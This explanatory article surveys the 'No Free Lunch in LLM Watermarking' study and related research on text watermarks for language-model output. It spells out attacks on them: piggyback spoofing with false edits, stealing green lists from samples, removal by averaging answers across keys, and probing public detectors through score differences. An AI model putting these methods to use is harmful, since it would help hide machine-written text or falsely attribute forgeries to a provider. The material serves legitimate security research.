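# "No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking": the Carnegie Mellon study of watermark design trade-offs

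## How text watermarks work and what the study tested

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model chooses. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program that has a secret value, called the key, can test for it. Finding the pattern is evidence that a particular model wrote the text. Lawmakers and AI companies are interested in using watermarks to trace machine-written fake news, phishing messages or schoolwork to its source.

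Designers have added features to text watermarks to make them harder to defeat or easier to use. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined three of these features and showed that each also gives an attacker a new way to erase or forge the watermark. (LLM stands for large language model.) These weaknesses come from how the watermark is put into the text.

### From next-token sampling to a green list

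A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. A standard formula called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The software then draws the next token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At most steps, several tokens would work equally well, and a watermark is embedded in the choice among them.

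*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that later papers call KGW, after the initials of its first three authors. Before each new token, the provider's software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token, and the model samples as usual. The split changes at each step because the preceding token changes. Anyone who has the key can rebuild all the splits from the finished text and count how many tokens were on the green list for their position. Detection takes little compute because it needs neither the model nor the prompt.

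Pang and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so half the vocabulary is green, and δ to 2. This bonus multiplies a green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. If "cold" and "wet" are the only plausible next words, equally likely, and only "cold" is green, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. If the model is 99% sure of a red word, the bonus can lower that word's chance only to about 93%. The watermark therefore mostly leaves forced choices alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack" (an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues), and its signal comes mainly from places where the model had real options. Text with few options carries little signal, and the failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found were typically memorised passages or rigid formats such as strings of dates and times.

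Detection is a matter of counting. In a text of l tokens, a writer who knows nothing of the key will hit about γl green tokens by luck. If the text actually has g of them, the z-score measures how many standard deviations g lies above that level:

z = (g − γl) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

A 200-token text would have an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 142 tokens are green, z = 42 / 7.07 ≈ 5.9. Pang and colleagues set the threshold for KGW at 4. A 200-token text needs 129 green tokens to reach that threshold, since 128 give only 3.96. The example text has 13 more than it needs.

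The figure of 142 comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whose theory predicts an average of at least that many green tokens in 200-token texts from a small model at these settings. They observed a higher average of 159.5, which corresponds to a z-score of about 8.4. With ordinary random sampling, 98.4% of their watermarked texts cleared the threshold. In theory, a threshold of z = 4 produces about three false alarms per 100,000 texts. Their tabulated runs of roughly 500 texts each had no false alarms, which is consistent with the theory, but the samples are far too small to confirm a rate that low. Human text that keeps repeating one phrase can still accumulate enough green tokens to cause a false alarm. This happens because the same pair of words always scores the same way, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

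*No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024), a summary for general readers, gives a real example in which Meta's Llama-2-7B continued the opening words of a biography of Alan Turing. The text had a z-score of 0.16 without a watermark and 5.98 with KGW, and its perplexity rose from 3.19 to 4.46. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the study used GPT-3 to calculate it. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a rough proxy for higher quality, but it does not measure truth, so a fluent falsehood can have low perplexity.

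### Unigram and Exp

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, simplified KGW. Their scheme, Unigram, uses the key alone to fix a single green list for every step. The bonus and the z-score work as before. Changing a token under KGW can stop both that token and the next from counting as green, because the next token's green list depends on it. Unigram limits the effect to the changed token, and Zhao and colleagues proved that their watermark is twice as robust to edits. They acknowledged that a fixed list is easier for an outsider to work out from samples, but prioritised robustness because they considered it the most important property of a watermark in practice.

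Exp, the third scheme in the study, uses random numbers to choose tokens instead of a green list. It comes from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023). The provider holds a sequence of keys, 256 in the study, and each key assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every token in the vocabulary. For each position in the text, the software takes the next key, raises each token's random number to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and picks the token with the largest result. The exponent favors likely tokens by just enough that, over random keys, each token is chosen with a probability of exactly p.

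This makes Exp an unbiased watermark, meaning that averaged over all keys, it leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, whereas KGW and Unigram shift them slightly. If the keys and the starting point were fixed, Exp would always produce the same text from the same prompt, so the software starts each response at a random place in the key sequence. To detect the mark, a program aligns the text with the key sequence, allowing for inserted and deleted words, and looks for a stretch where the chosen tokens had unusually high random numbers. It then computes a p-value, the probability that a text unrelated to the keys would match them at least as well.

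Pang and colleagues set the threshold for Exp at a p-value of 0.05. This is much looser than a z-score of 4, since the detector would flag one in 20 unwatermarked texts. The looser threshold makes the watermark easier to forge and harder to remove, so success rates against Exp are not strictly comparable with those against the other two schemes. In the experiments that gave KGW or Unigram several keys, the team adjusted the thresholds to keep the false positive rate below one in 1,000.

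### Two kinds of attack and three useful features

An attacker may try to remove a watermark or to spoof it. Removal means getting good text from a watermarked model without the detector flagging it as watermarked. The text must still be good because anyone can destroy a watermark by wrecking the text. A student might try removal to hand in a model's essay as original work. Spoofing means making text that the detector attributes to a model that did not write it. Someone with a grudge against an AI company could post fake news that carries the company's watermark and blame its model. For both attacks, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that end on the side of the detection threshold that the attacker wants.

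Each feature the study examined has a sensible purpose but can also help an attacker. Robustness is a watermark's ability to remain detectable after someone edits the text. It makes removal harder, but it also allows piggyback spoofing, in which an attacker changes a few words of watermarked text. Using multiple keys protects against stealing, in which an attacker infers the watermark's pattern from many samples of a model's output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested that a provider hold several keys and choose one at random for each response, but Pang and colleagues found that variation between keys makes the watermark easier to remove. A public detector lets anyone submit text and learn whether, or how strongly, it is watermarked. A teacher or an editor could then check a text without the company's help, but an attacker could also use the results to guide removal or spoofing.

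### How the paper changed

The work first appeared in February 2024 as a preprint by Pang, Hu and colleagues, titled *Attacking LLM Watermarks by Exploiting Their Strengths*. They presented it under the same title as a poster at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The version with the "no free lunch" title followed in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, another large conference in the field.

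The preprint and the NeurIPS version differ in more than their titles. The preprint's abstract lists quality preservation, robustness and public detectors as the properties that attackers can exploit. The NeurIPS abstract refers only to "common design choices", and in the paper itself multiple keys replace quality preservation. The attack behind both labels is the same. When a provider uses many keys, the output averaged over them stays close to what the model would have written without a watermark, and the attacker recovers that average. The preprint gave poorer text as the drawback of using fewer keys, while the final paper gives weaker protection against watermark stealing. The second framing seems more useful to a provider, who has to choose a number of keys and can now see that more keys make the averaging attack easier and fewer make stealing easier.

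### The experiments and their limits

Pang and colleagues took 500 prompts from OpenGen, a dataset of passages for a model to continue, and ran them through Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B with each of the three watermarks at its default settings. They limited the generated text to 200 tokens for KGW and Unigram, and to 70 for Exp because its detector is slow. The attackers do not know the watermark keys. They use the services that a provider offers its customers, and the number of queries they need grows only moderately with the length of the text.

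Both models are small and old. Meta released OPT, the 1.3-billion-parameter model, in 2022 and Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter one, in 2023. The attacks don't depend on a model being weak, so there is little reason to think a larger one would be immune, though the numbers may well differ. The watermarks would also have been harder to detect from the start if the study had used chat answers instead of open-ended continuation, which gives a model more freedom in what it writes. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested their scheme on typical user instructions with Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow them, only about 25% of the responses were detectable at a p-value of 0.01 or below, at a median length of around 100 tokens.

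The paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that randomness plays little part in the attacks and repeated runs gave consistent results. For a success rate measured on 500 texts, chance can move the result by roughly four percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, and by about two when it is near 96%. Small gaps between schemes or models therefore deserve little weight.

A third limit is that the study tested only KGW, Unigram and Exp, which all tie the mark to particular tokens. Pang and colleagues left out watermarks based on the meaning of a passage, which other researchers have proposed. They also acknowledge that their removal attack, which exploits the use of multiple keys, does not directly apply to a 2024 design by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. That design uses error-correcting codes and does not need several keys to resist stealing.

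The "no free lunch" of the title sums up what happened when the team attacked three well-known watermarks. Virginia Smith, one of the paper's authors, said informally in Carnegie Mellon University's *Watermarked LLMs Offer Benefits, but Leading Strategies Come With Tradeoffs* that "you don't get anything for free." In machine learning, the phrase also names a family of theorems from the 1990s, which prove that no method of optimisation or learning beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. The watermarking paper proves nothing so general. Its proofs, such as a bound on how many words an attacker can insert into Unigram text before the expected score falls below the threshold, concern particular schemes under particular assumptions.

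The robustness result comes closest to a general law because it follows almost directly from the definition. If edited text still passes the detector, so does text edited with bad intent. The Carnegie Mellon study supports its three trade-offs mainly with attacks that worked. *Catch-22*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is more theoretical. It uses information theory to describe a different trade-off, between a watermark's robustness to editing and how easily people without the key can notice it.

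## Robustness: edited text keeps its watermark

In piggyback spoofing, an attacker changes a few words in text that a watermarked model wrote and passes off the result as the model's work. Pang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a biography of Alan Turing. The attacker changes his nationality from British to American, his dates from 1912–1954 to 1950–1994, his age at death from 41 to 43, and one of the fields he contributed to from chemistry to musicology. Both versions have a z-score of 5.98, so the detector still attributes the text to Llama-2-7B despite the five false details. The attack needs only one response from the model, whereas forging text by stealing the watermark can take millions of tokens of output.

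The earlier 200-token example, with 142 green tokens and a z-score of about 5.9, shows why so few edits make little difference. Suppose an attacker replaces three tokens in different places. Under KGW, each replacement affects at most two scored positions, its own and the next. Even if all six positions were green and turn red, 136 green tokens remain and z = 36 / 7.07 ≈ 5.1. Usually about half of the six will be green again by chance, and the score will hardly change.

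The study's formal definition of robustness counts edits regardless of whether they change the meaning, so changing a birth year to a false one is treated the same as correcting a typo.

### How much an attacker can add

The study's first theorem puts a number on this for Unigram, which has a single fixed green list. Take a watermarked text of l tokens with score z, and suppose an attacker who does not know the key inserts s more. On average, γs of the new tokens will be green. The green count therefore rises by γs, but so does the count expected by chance, and the surplus g − γl stays the same. Only the standard deviation grows, because the text is longer. The expected score becomes:

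z′ = z√(l / (l + s))

Requiring z′ to be at least the threshold T and rearranging gives the limit:

s/l ≤ (z² − T²) / T²

If the 200-token example came from Unigram, z² would be about 35.3 and T² would be 16, which gives a ratio of inserted to original tokens of about 1.2. An attacker could insert about 240 tokens, more than the model wrote, before the expected score fell below 4. With a stronger watermark that scored 8.4 on a text of the same length, the limit would be about 680.

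The theorem describes an average, so a text at the limit would pass only about half the time. Pang and colleagues measured the actual limits on Unigram texts of various lengths and scores, and 85.78% of them satisfied the inequality.

KGW tolerates fewer insertions because an inserted token changes the green list for the token after it, which the model had chosen using a different list. In the example, that next token had a 71% chance of being green and now has only a 50% chance. Each insertion therefore reduces the surplus of green tokens as well as lengthening the text. A rough calculation puts the limit for insertions scattered through the example near 50 tokens instead of 240. Inserting one continuous block would change the green list for only one of the original tokens, so the limit would return to nearly 240. KGW can also base each list on several preceding tokens, and Pang and colleagues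 found that a version using four could tolerate fewer scattered insertions than the version using one.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, the team tested these limits by inserting toxic words at random positions and recording the largest share that still left the text above the detection threshold. For all three watermarks, the median was over 20% of the original length, or 40 tokens in a 200-token text. OpenAI's moderation model, which rates how likely a text is to break the company's usage rules, gave the original texts an average score of about 0.01 and the edited texts a median score above 0.8. Few readers would believe that a commercial model had scattered insults at random through a passage, so the experiment is better evidence of how much inserted text the watermarks tolerate than of a likely attack.

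In a second, more realistic experiment, the team had GPT-4 make small changes to KGW-watermarked texts from Llama-2-7B so that they became false. The detector still recognised 94.17% of the edited texts, and their perplexity was only slightly higher than before. The researchers read 100 edited texts chosen at random and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. If the two rates are independent, about 87% of attempts produced a fluent falsehood that the detector still recognised as watermarked. In one published example, changing a single word reduced Usain Bolt's Olympic gold medals from eight to three, and the z-score was still 5.58. Results were similar for the Unigram and Exp watermarks and for the smaller model OPT-1.3B.

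### What a positive result means

Pang and colleagues based their first guideline for providers on these experiments. They wrote that robust watermarks are "not suitable as proof of content authenticity alone" and that a provider that wants to prevent spoofing may have to add a fragile watermark based on a signature. In Carnegie Mellon University's article about the study, Pang also warned the public that a positive result means only that a large portion of the tokens very probably came from the model, not that it wrote the whole sentence. Even this may overstate the model's share, since in the Unigram example above it would have written just 200 of the 440 tokens.

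A detector that could identify the altered words would solve much of the problem, but a robust watermark carries too little information per token. In the 200-token example, 58 of the model's own tokens are red, while a word that an attacker chooses is green half the time, so the colour of a single token is very weak evidence of who chose it. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies when a detector can find the positions that still carry the watermark after people have edited a text. It starts from the premise that statisticians understand this problem much less well than ordinary detection.

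### Adding a signature

Unlike a robust watermark, a digital signature does not survive edits to the text. The provider uses a hash function to reduce the text to a short string of bits, then uses a private key to turn those bits into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If someone changes a single letter, the hash changes and the check fails.

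Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hid the signature in the text itself. The model first writes a passage normally, and the software signs it. The model then continues in short blocks of tokens, and the software redraws each block until its hash matches the next bit of the signature. A reader with the public key can recover the bits and check them against the opening passage. Because the check uses no secret, the reader does not have to trust the provider to run it honestly.

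However, changing one word in the signed passage makes the signature check fail. A student could therefore hide an essay's origin with almost no effort, which is why Pang and colleagues recommended using a signature alongside a robust watermark, not in place of one. A valid signature then means that the signed text is unchanged. If the signature check fails but the watermark is still detectable, someone has edited the model's text.

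Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind called *Bileve*. It signs the first 44 tokens and stores the signature in the next 256, one bit per token. It also ranks the candidates for each token partly by secret random numbers, similar to those in Exp, which leaves a statistical signal across the whole text. When the team randomly edited 10% of the tokens in texts from OPT-1.3B, detection by a signature alone fell from every text to none, while Bileve still traced at least 99.8% of the texts to the model.

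A later test was much less favourable. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Bileve's published code on Llama-3.2-1B, and the signature check failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. Bileve signs the numbers that stand for tokens, but the detector receives ordinary characters and may split some words into different tokens. Feng and colleagues were presenting a rival design, but their diagnosis is convincing because every text passed when they supplied the original token numbers. Forcing each token to carry a particular bit also harmed the writing. Bileve's perplexity was 62.2, about six times the rival's.

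Cryptographers have meanwhile worked on signatures that remain valid after mild changes to the text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) called for such a signature, and Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) constructed one in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. They sign a special hash that lets a checker test whether another text is close to the signed one. Each block of text carries the signature of the block before it.

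A small falsehood would still pass this check, because a text with one wrong date is close to the original. But the checker can also recover the original wording, so a reader could compare the two versions to find the change. The construction is a theoretical result and covers only substitutions, because an inserted word would shift everything after it out of alignment with the blocks.

### Tying the watermark to meaning

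Another option is a watermark that survives a paraphrase but disappears when the meaning changes. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained a separate model to read a whole text and produce a green list from its meaning. During training, they rewarded similar lists for paraphrases and different lists for texts with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. The detector derives the list from the text it receives, so a spoofed text should produce the wrong list. Since the list depends on the complete text, the provider has to generate an answer without a watermark and then have a model rewrite it with one.

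An and colleagues measured how often the detector scored a watermarked text above an unwatermarked one, where guessing would give 50%. Across two models and two datasets, the figure was 96–99% for unedited text and 67–81% for paraphrases. It fell to 19–38% after spoofing, whereas KGW stayed at 94% or more. The method therefore worked against the kinds of spoofing the team had trained it on. The team did not test the harder case of neutral factual errors, such as a wrong birth year, which Pang and colleagues produced in their second experiment.

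A watermark that disappears also leaves no evidence of tampering. Its absence clears the provider, but Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) objected in *DualGuard* that it does not identify the malicious text or show where it came from. DualGuard uses one watermark for harmless passages and another for malicious ones, so if a malicious passage lacks the second, someone probably altered it after the model wrote it. On news text from OPT-1.3B, the method caught 35% of spoofed texts at a 5% false alarm rate and 82% at a 10% rate. It also depends on recognising malicious content, so it can miss a false date, which looks harmless.

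### Cocktail: two signals and three verdicts

Feng and colleagues' own design, Cocktail, came out in August 2026. To detect edits, it puts two green-list signals into every token, each with its own key. It doesn't judge the meaning of the edits or need a signature.

The robust signal's green list depends on a short window of text, essentially the preceding token, as in KGW, while the fragile signal's green list depends on everything written so far. Changing one word disturbs the robust signal at about two positions but the fragile signal at every position from there to the end. Before computing either list, the software strips invisible characters, ignores capitalisation and extra spaces, and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets. The fragile signal therefore depends on what a reader sees rather than on token IDs, which avoids the fault Feng and colleagues found in Bileve.

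The software adjusts the model's probabilities in 30 rounds before choosing each token. Each round belongs to one of the two signals and moves probability from red tokens to green ones. If "cold" and "wet" are equally likely and only "cold" is green, one round raises the chance of "cold" from 50% to 75%. If only "wet" is green, the chance of "cold" falls to 25%. These shifts cancel out over random keys, so Cocktail is an unbiased watermark. A provider can assign more rounds to the robust signal if tracing text matters more than catching edits.

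The detector calculates a z-score for each signal. It returns "No-Watermark" if the robust score is below its threshold, "Intact" if both scores clear their thresholds, and "Tampered" if only the robust score does. In one example, changing nine words turned a cheerful passage about Miami's tiki bars into a gloomy one. The robust score fell from 11.29 to 10.63, while the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78.

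Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on two models and two sets of prompts, with 500 texts for each combination. It flagged between 89.5% and 100% of tampered texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. KGW, Unigram and two other single-signal schemes caught at most 23.1%. Those four were not designed to reveal tampering, so the large gap is unsurprising, but it confirms that one score cannot both recognise edited text as watermarked and reveal the edits. Cocktail gave up some robustness in return. After paraphrasing, even the version with four robust rounds for every fragile one recognised 83–92% of texts, one to seven percentage points behind Unigram.

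The tests used heavier edits than the small factual changes in the Carnegie Mellon study's second experiment, some of which altered a single word. The random substitutions replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens, and the limit on sentiment changes ranged from 5% to 30% of the words. In principle, changing one word near the beginning is enough to ruin the fragile signal, but a change near the end affects only the last few positions. An edit nine-tentths of the way through would leave roughly nine-tenths of the fragile score, which might still be normal for unedited text. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest scoring the final part of a text separately, but they have not yet tested the idea.

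The models were also small, with about one billion and four billion parameters. Cocktail's two signals have to share the positions where several words would fit. If a larger model's next word is more predictable, both signals will be weaker in a text of the same length.

"Tampered" is a harsh label, because the verdict shows only that the wording has changed. An editor who corrects a spelling mistake triggers it just as a forger does. *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, September 2026) describes a design that narrows the search by dividing a text into blocks of eight tokens and flagging the edited ones. Its most sensitive setting lowers text quality. Perplexity on Qwen3-8B rose from about 2 to 67, or to 30 in a version that gave the model more choice of words at the block boundaries. At that setting, the detector flagged 93% of the blocks with harmless edits and 90% of those with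 malicious ones, so a person still has to read the flagged words to tell a correction from a forgery.

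## Multiple keys: harder to steal, easier to remove

An attacker who steals a watermark can put it into any text, including text the model would refuse to write, whereas a piggyback spoofer can only alter what the model has already written. A provider can make stealing harder by using several keys, the second feature Pang and colleagues examined.

### Why a single key leaks

With one key, KGW favours the same words after the same preceding word in every response. In the earlier example, it writes "cold" 88% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker can't see this excess in one response, but it becomes obvious over thousands. Once they have learned enough of the green lists this way, they can have another model write text that favours green words.

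Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) note in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* that an earlier team used this kind of theft to forge one KGW variant for under $50.

Suppose the provider picks one of three keys at random for each response. "Cold" might be green and "wet" red under two of the keys, and the reverse under the third. Over many responses, "cold" would appear about 63% of the time. With more keys, the share usually moves closer to 50%. The attacker sees a blend of the keys' patterns, and a forgery based on that blend matches no single key well.

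### Why several keys average out

The same blending helps someone who wants to remove the watermark. Averaged over many keys, the output of all three schemes matches the original model's, exactly or nearly. If the provider draws a new key for each request, a user can repeat a request and combine the answers to estimate which words would be most likely without a watermark. A text that uses those words carries little of any one key's pattern and still reads well, because it follows the original model's word probabilities.

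The study's second theorem estimates how often this works for KGW and Unigram, assuming greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the token with the highest score. At each step, a few other tokens score close enough to the original model's top token for the green bonus to lift them above it. The theorem gives the probability that the top token is still the most common choice across n answers, each under a different key.

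With three keys, three rivals and a vocabulary that is half green, the top token has a 50% chance of being green under at least two keys. In that case it wins, because a rival with the same bonus cannot overtake it. The top token has a three-in-eight chance of being green under exactly one key. Under the formula, it then wins only if all three rivals are red under both other keys, which has a 1 in 64 chance. The total chance of winning is about 51%, barely above the 50% from a single answer.

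The probability rises to 59% with seven keys and 71% with 13. Pang and colleagues give only the 71% figure, but the others follow from their formula. The improvement comes mostly from cases where the top token is green under slightly fewer than half the keys. With 13 keys, it is green under exactly six about 21% of the time. A rival token would then have to be green under at least six of the other seven keys to match it, so the top token wins in about 82% of these cases.

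The formula is cautious because it treats ties as defeats. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the top token at every position, since the z-score only has to fall below the threshold. But models often sample at random instead of decoding greedily, and Pang and colleagues could not derive a tight bound for KGW and Unigram in that case, so their evidence there is experimental. Exp is easier to analyse. If the original model gives a word a 60% chance, that word will make up the majority of 13 answers under independent keys about 77% of the time.

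### Three keys as a compromise

The team measured the trade-off by attacking KGW on Llama-2-7B while varying the number of keys it used. The stealing attack used 2.2 million tokens of watermarked output and assumed the attacker also knew the unwatermarked model's probabilities. The detector checked each text against every key and reported the highest score. Each extra key gives unwatermarked text another chance to score high by luck, so the detection threshold must rise to keep the false positive rate the same. If the keys behave independently, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 requires a z-score threshold of about 3.1 with one key, 3.4 with three and 3.6 with seven.

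Spoofing with a stolen watermark succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three and almost never with more than seven. Removal succeeded 36.2% of the time with three keys and over 97% with more than seven. In one example, a biography of Alan Turing, removal lowered the z-score from 5.98 to 2.40 and the perplexity from 4.46 to 4.05. More keys generally improved the attacker's text because they gave a closer estimate of the original model.

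The results were similar for Unigram and for OPT-1.3B. Exp, which used 256 keys, was also vulnerable to removal. Pang and colleagues did not test stealing on Exp because they considered its many keys a sufficient defence. They may not be sufficient, because Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, cite earlier work that forged Exp's watermark by training another model on watermarked text.

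Pang and colleagues concluded that three keys was the best choice against both attacks. Even so, more than a third of removal attempts succeed, as do 13% of spoofing attempts. If spoofing attempts are independent, someone who posts ten forgeries has a 75% chance that at least one will pass. A provider that mainly wants to catch copied essays might prefer one key, while one that worries about false attribution might prefer many.

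The protection against stealing may also be weaker than the 13% figure implies. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, 2025) tested a KGW variant and found that, with three keys, 61% of forgery attempts produced a harmful text that matched at least one key. Their forger had an easier task because it could learn from up to eight million tokens, the watermark was stronger, and the false positive rate was looser, at 1%. Still, the comparison suggests that three keys offer much less protection against an attacker with more data.

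Aremu and colleagues proposed accepting a text only if exactly one key matches, since a forger who has learned a blend of keys often triggers several. This reduced the forger's success rate from 75% with a single key to 35% with three keys and 21% with four. They also proved that the rate cannot exceed 42% with four keys if every key is equally likely to match a forgery and the matches are independent. In tests where attackers first tried to sort the samples by key, up to 62% of forgeries passed. An honest writer who combines two of the model's answers can also trigger two keys, so the team recommends reviewing such cases rather than automatically accusing the writer. They did not test whether attackers could remove the watermark by repeating prompts, although their method uses a random key for every response, as that attack requires.

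### Limits on queries

In their second guideline, Pang and colleagues warn providers of this trade-off and add that "limiting users' query rates can help to mitigate both attacks." To test this, they kept three keys but gave the stealing attack fewer tokens to learn from, and the attack's success rate fell significantly.

"No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking" does not report a similar test for removal. The 2.2 million tokens in the stealing experiment amount to 11,000 responses of 200 tokens, but a thief needs to collect them only once to forge many texts. Removal takes new queries for every text, in proportion to its length, so one short essay requires far fewer. A limit strict enough to prevent stealing could still let a patient student remove the watermark from an occasional assignment. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, which is one reason the paper also recommends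 identity checks and anomaly detection.

### A fixed key for each user

The averaging attack relies on the provider using different keys when a prompt is repeated. A provider could prevent this by giving each user a fixed key. With KGW or Unigram, repeated answers would then use the same green lists, and averaging them would only reproduce the watermarked model's preferences. Someone with several accounts would still get answers generated with several keys. With Exp, the provider would also have to fix the starting point, which would reduce the variety of answers.

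Each user would also see text watermarked with only one key, which is the easiest case for stealing. A forgery made with that key would point to the thief's own account, which might deter some people. The forgery could still embarrass the provider if the public learned only that the text carried the company's watermark. Honest users would lose some privacy, because the watermark would identify their account as well as the model.

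Multiple keys also make detection harder. *WaterPool*, a 2024 paper that separates a watermark's choice of key from the way it marks the text, describes a general conflict between using a large pool of keys during generation and easily recovering the right one during detection. A detector that receives an anonymous text may have to try every user's key. With a million users, keeping the overall false positive rate at one in 1,000 would require a z-score of about 6.0. The earlier 200-token example, at 5.9, would narrowly miss that threshold. Texts at the average of 8.4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed would pass, but fewer edits would be enough to push them below it.

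*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies how to trace text to individual users with provable guarantees. For watermarks that outsiders cannot detect, the amount of text that must survive editing depends mainly on the length of the hidden message and the level of security. For other watermarks, the proof requires the altered text to contain essentially everything the model ever wrote for the attacker, though such schemes may do better in practice than the proof guarantees.

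### Pseudorandom codes

Cryptographers call a watermark undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can tell watermarked output from the original model's. Lin and colleagues use a definition that lets the observer choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers. Exp meets this standard only for a single query.

Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes achieve undetectability with one key. The software uses the key to generate bit strings that look random to everyone else, then uses these strings to guide the choice of tokens. The key's owner can recognise a string even after some of its bits have changed, because it belongs to an error-correcting code. The watermark doesn't consistently favour any word across responses, so a thief can't learn anything about it by counting words.

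The Carnegie Mellon team's removal attack exploits differences between keys. A watermark with a single key has no such differences, but it may still be removable. On average, answers with an undetectable watermark also match the original model's output, and the code is recognisable only if enough of it survives in one text. Pang and colleagues leave other attacks on these schemes to future work.

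The guarantee is a theorem, but it depends on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. For example, *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves that its framework can represent an undetectable scheme if a version of the "learning parity with noise" problem is hard. Aremu and colleagues warn that cryptographic watermarks may also be less efficient or less robust than the simpler schemes already in use.

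### Limits that remain with one key

Changing the number of keys cannot stop every removal attack. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly reducing quality. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether one response is as good as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead from one good response to almost any other. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

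The second assumption is more demanding, because a question with only one good answer gives the attacker nothing to switch to, though it also leaves no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first assumption will get easier to meet as models improve, because checking a response is usually easier than writing one. Their attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of a text and can replace an essay with a different one that would earn the same grade. Weak watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of edits, remain possible. The team also tested an attack on all three schemes that the Carnegie Mellon study examined. On KGW, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, while GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

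The theorems in *Catch-22*, by Kuheli Pratihar and Debdeep Mukhopadhyay, show that any watermark that changes the model's probabilities leaves a statistical trace that grows with the length of the text, which helps explain why a single KGW key leaks. Editing weakens the key owner's signal quadratically, so if edits halve the surplus of green tokens, the information in the text falls to roughly a quarter. Strengthening the signal to compensate also enlarges the trace. These are limits on information, and *Catch-22* notes that an outsider's ability to exploit the trace also depends on access to a detector. Experiments with paraphrased text from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B agreed with the predictions.

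Other researchers have tried to make watermarks harder to steal without adding keys. Lengthening KGW's window of preceding tokens gives a thief many more combinations to learn, but makes the watermark less robust. Shen and colleagues' scheme, SEEK, sorts tokens into a few groups and divides the vocabulary into the same number of parts. Each group in the window controls the green tokens in one part, so if an edit removes one member of a group, another can take its place. They call these interchangeable tokens "equivalent texture keys", but the provider still has only one secret key.

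With a six-token window, SEEK reduced spoofing success to 7–18%, compared with 85–95% for a KGW variant with a four-token window. Much of this gain came from the longer window, since the KGW variant's rate fell to 10–31% when it also used six tokens. SEEK had a clearer advantage in surviving edits. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, the detector recognised 69–86% of those marked with SEEK at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 50–60% for the six-token KGW variant. A stronger paraphraser reduced SEEK's figure to 37–53%. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Shen and colleagues write that the method "expands the trade-off boundary", which fits these results better than an early abstract's claim that it "breaks" the trade-off.

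A provider could also keep one key and check for forgeries with a statistical test developed by Gloaguen and colleagues. A thief learns the green lists best for common phrases, so a forgery tends to have more green tokens where its wording is common. Genuine watermarked text does not show this pattern. With 3,000 tokens, the test caught at least 91% of forgeries at a 1% false positive rate. With 500 tokens, it caught only 16–62%, so a provider would often need to combine several texts from the same source.

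The team offers no theoretical guarantee that the test will catch a forgery, and expects a thief who learns the lists more adaptively might avoid leaving the pattern. The test is also designed to catch forgers who learn a watermark from samples, so it would find little in a piggybacked text, most of which really is watermarked.

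## Public detectors: attacks, the noise defence and current rules

An editor who receives a suspicious article cannot check it for a watermark without the secret key. If the provider published the key, anyone could forge or erase the watermark. With a public detector, the third feature in the Carnegie Mellon study, the provider keeps the key and runs the test for anyone who submits a text. Pang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can submit enough texts can still forge or erase the watermark without the key.

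### How a score reveals the pattern

Suppose the detector returns a z-score, and someone submits a 200-token text, replaces one word and submits it again. Under Unigram, the score rises by 0.14 if a green word replaces a red one and falls by 0.14 if the reverse happens. Under KGW, the new word also changes the green list for the next word, so the score can move by up to 0.28. Under both schemes, the difference in scores shows which version carries more of the watermark.

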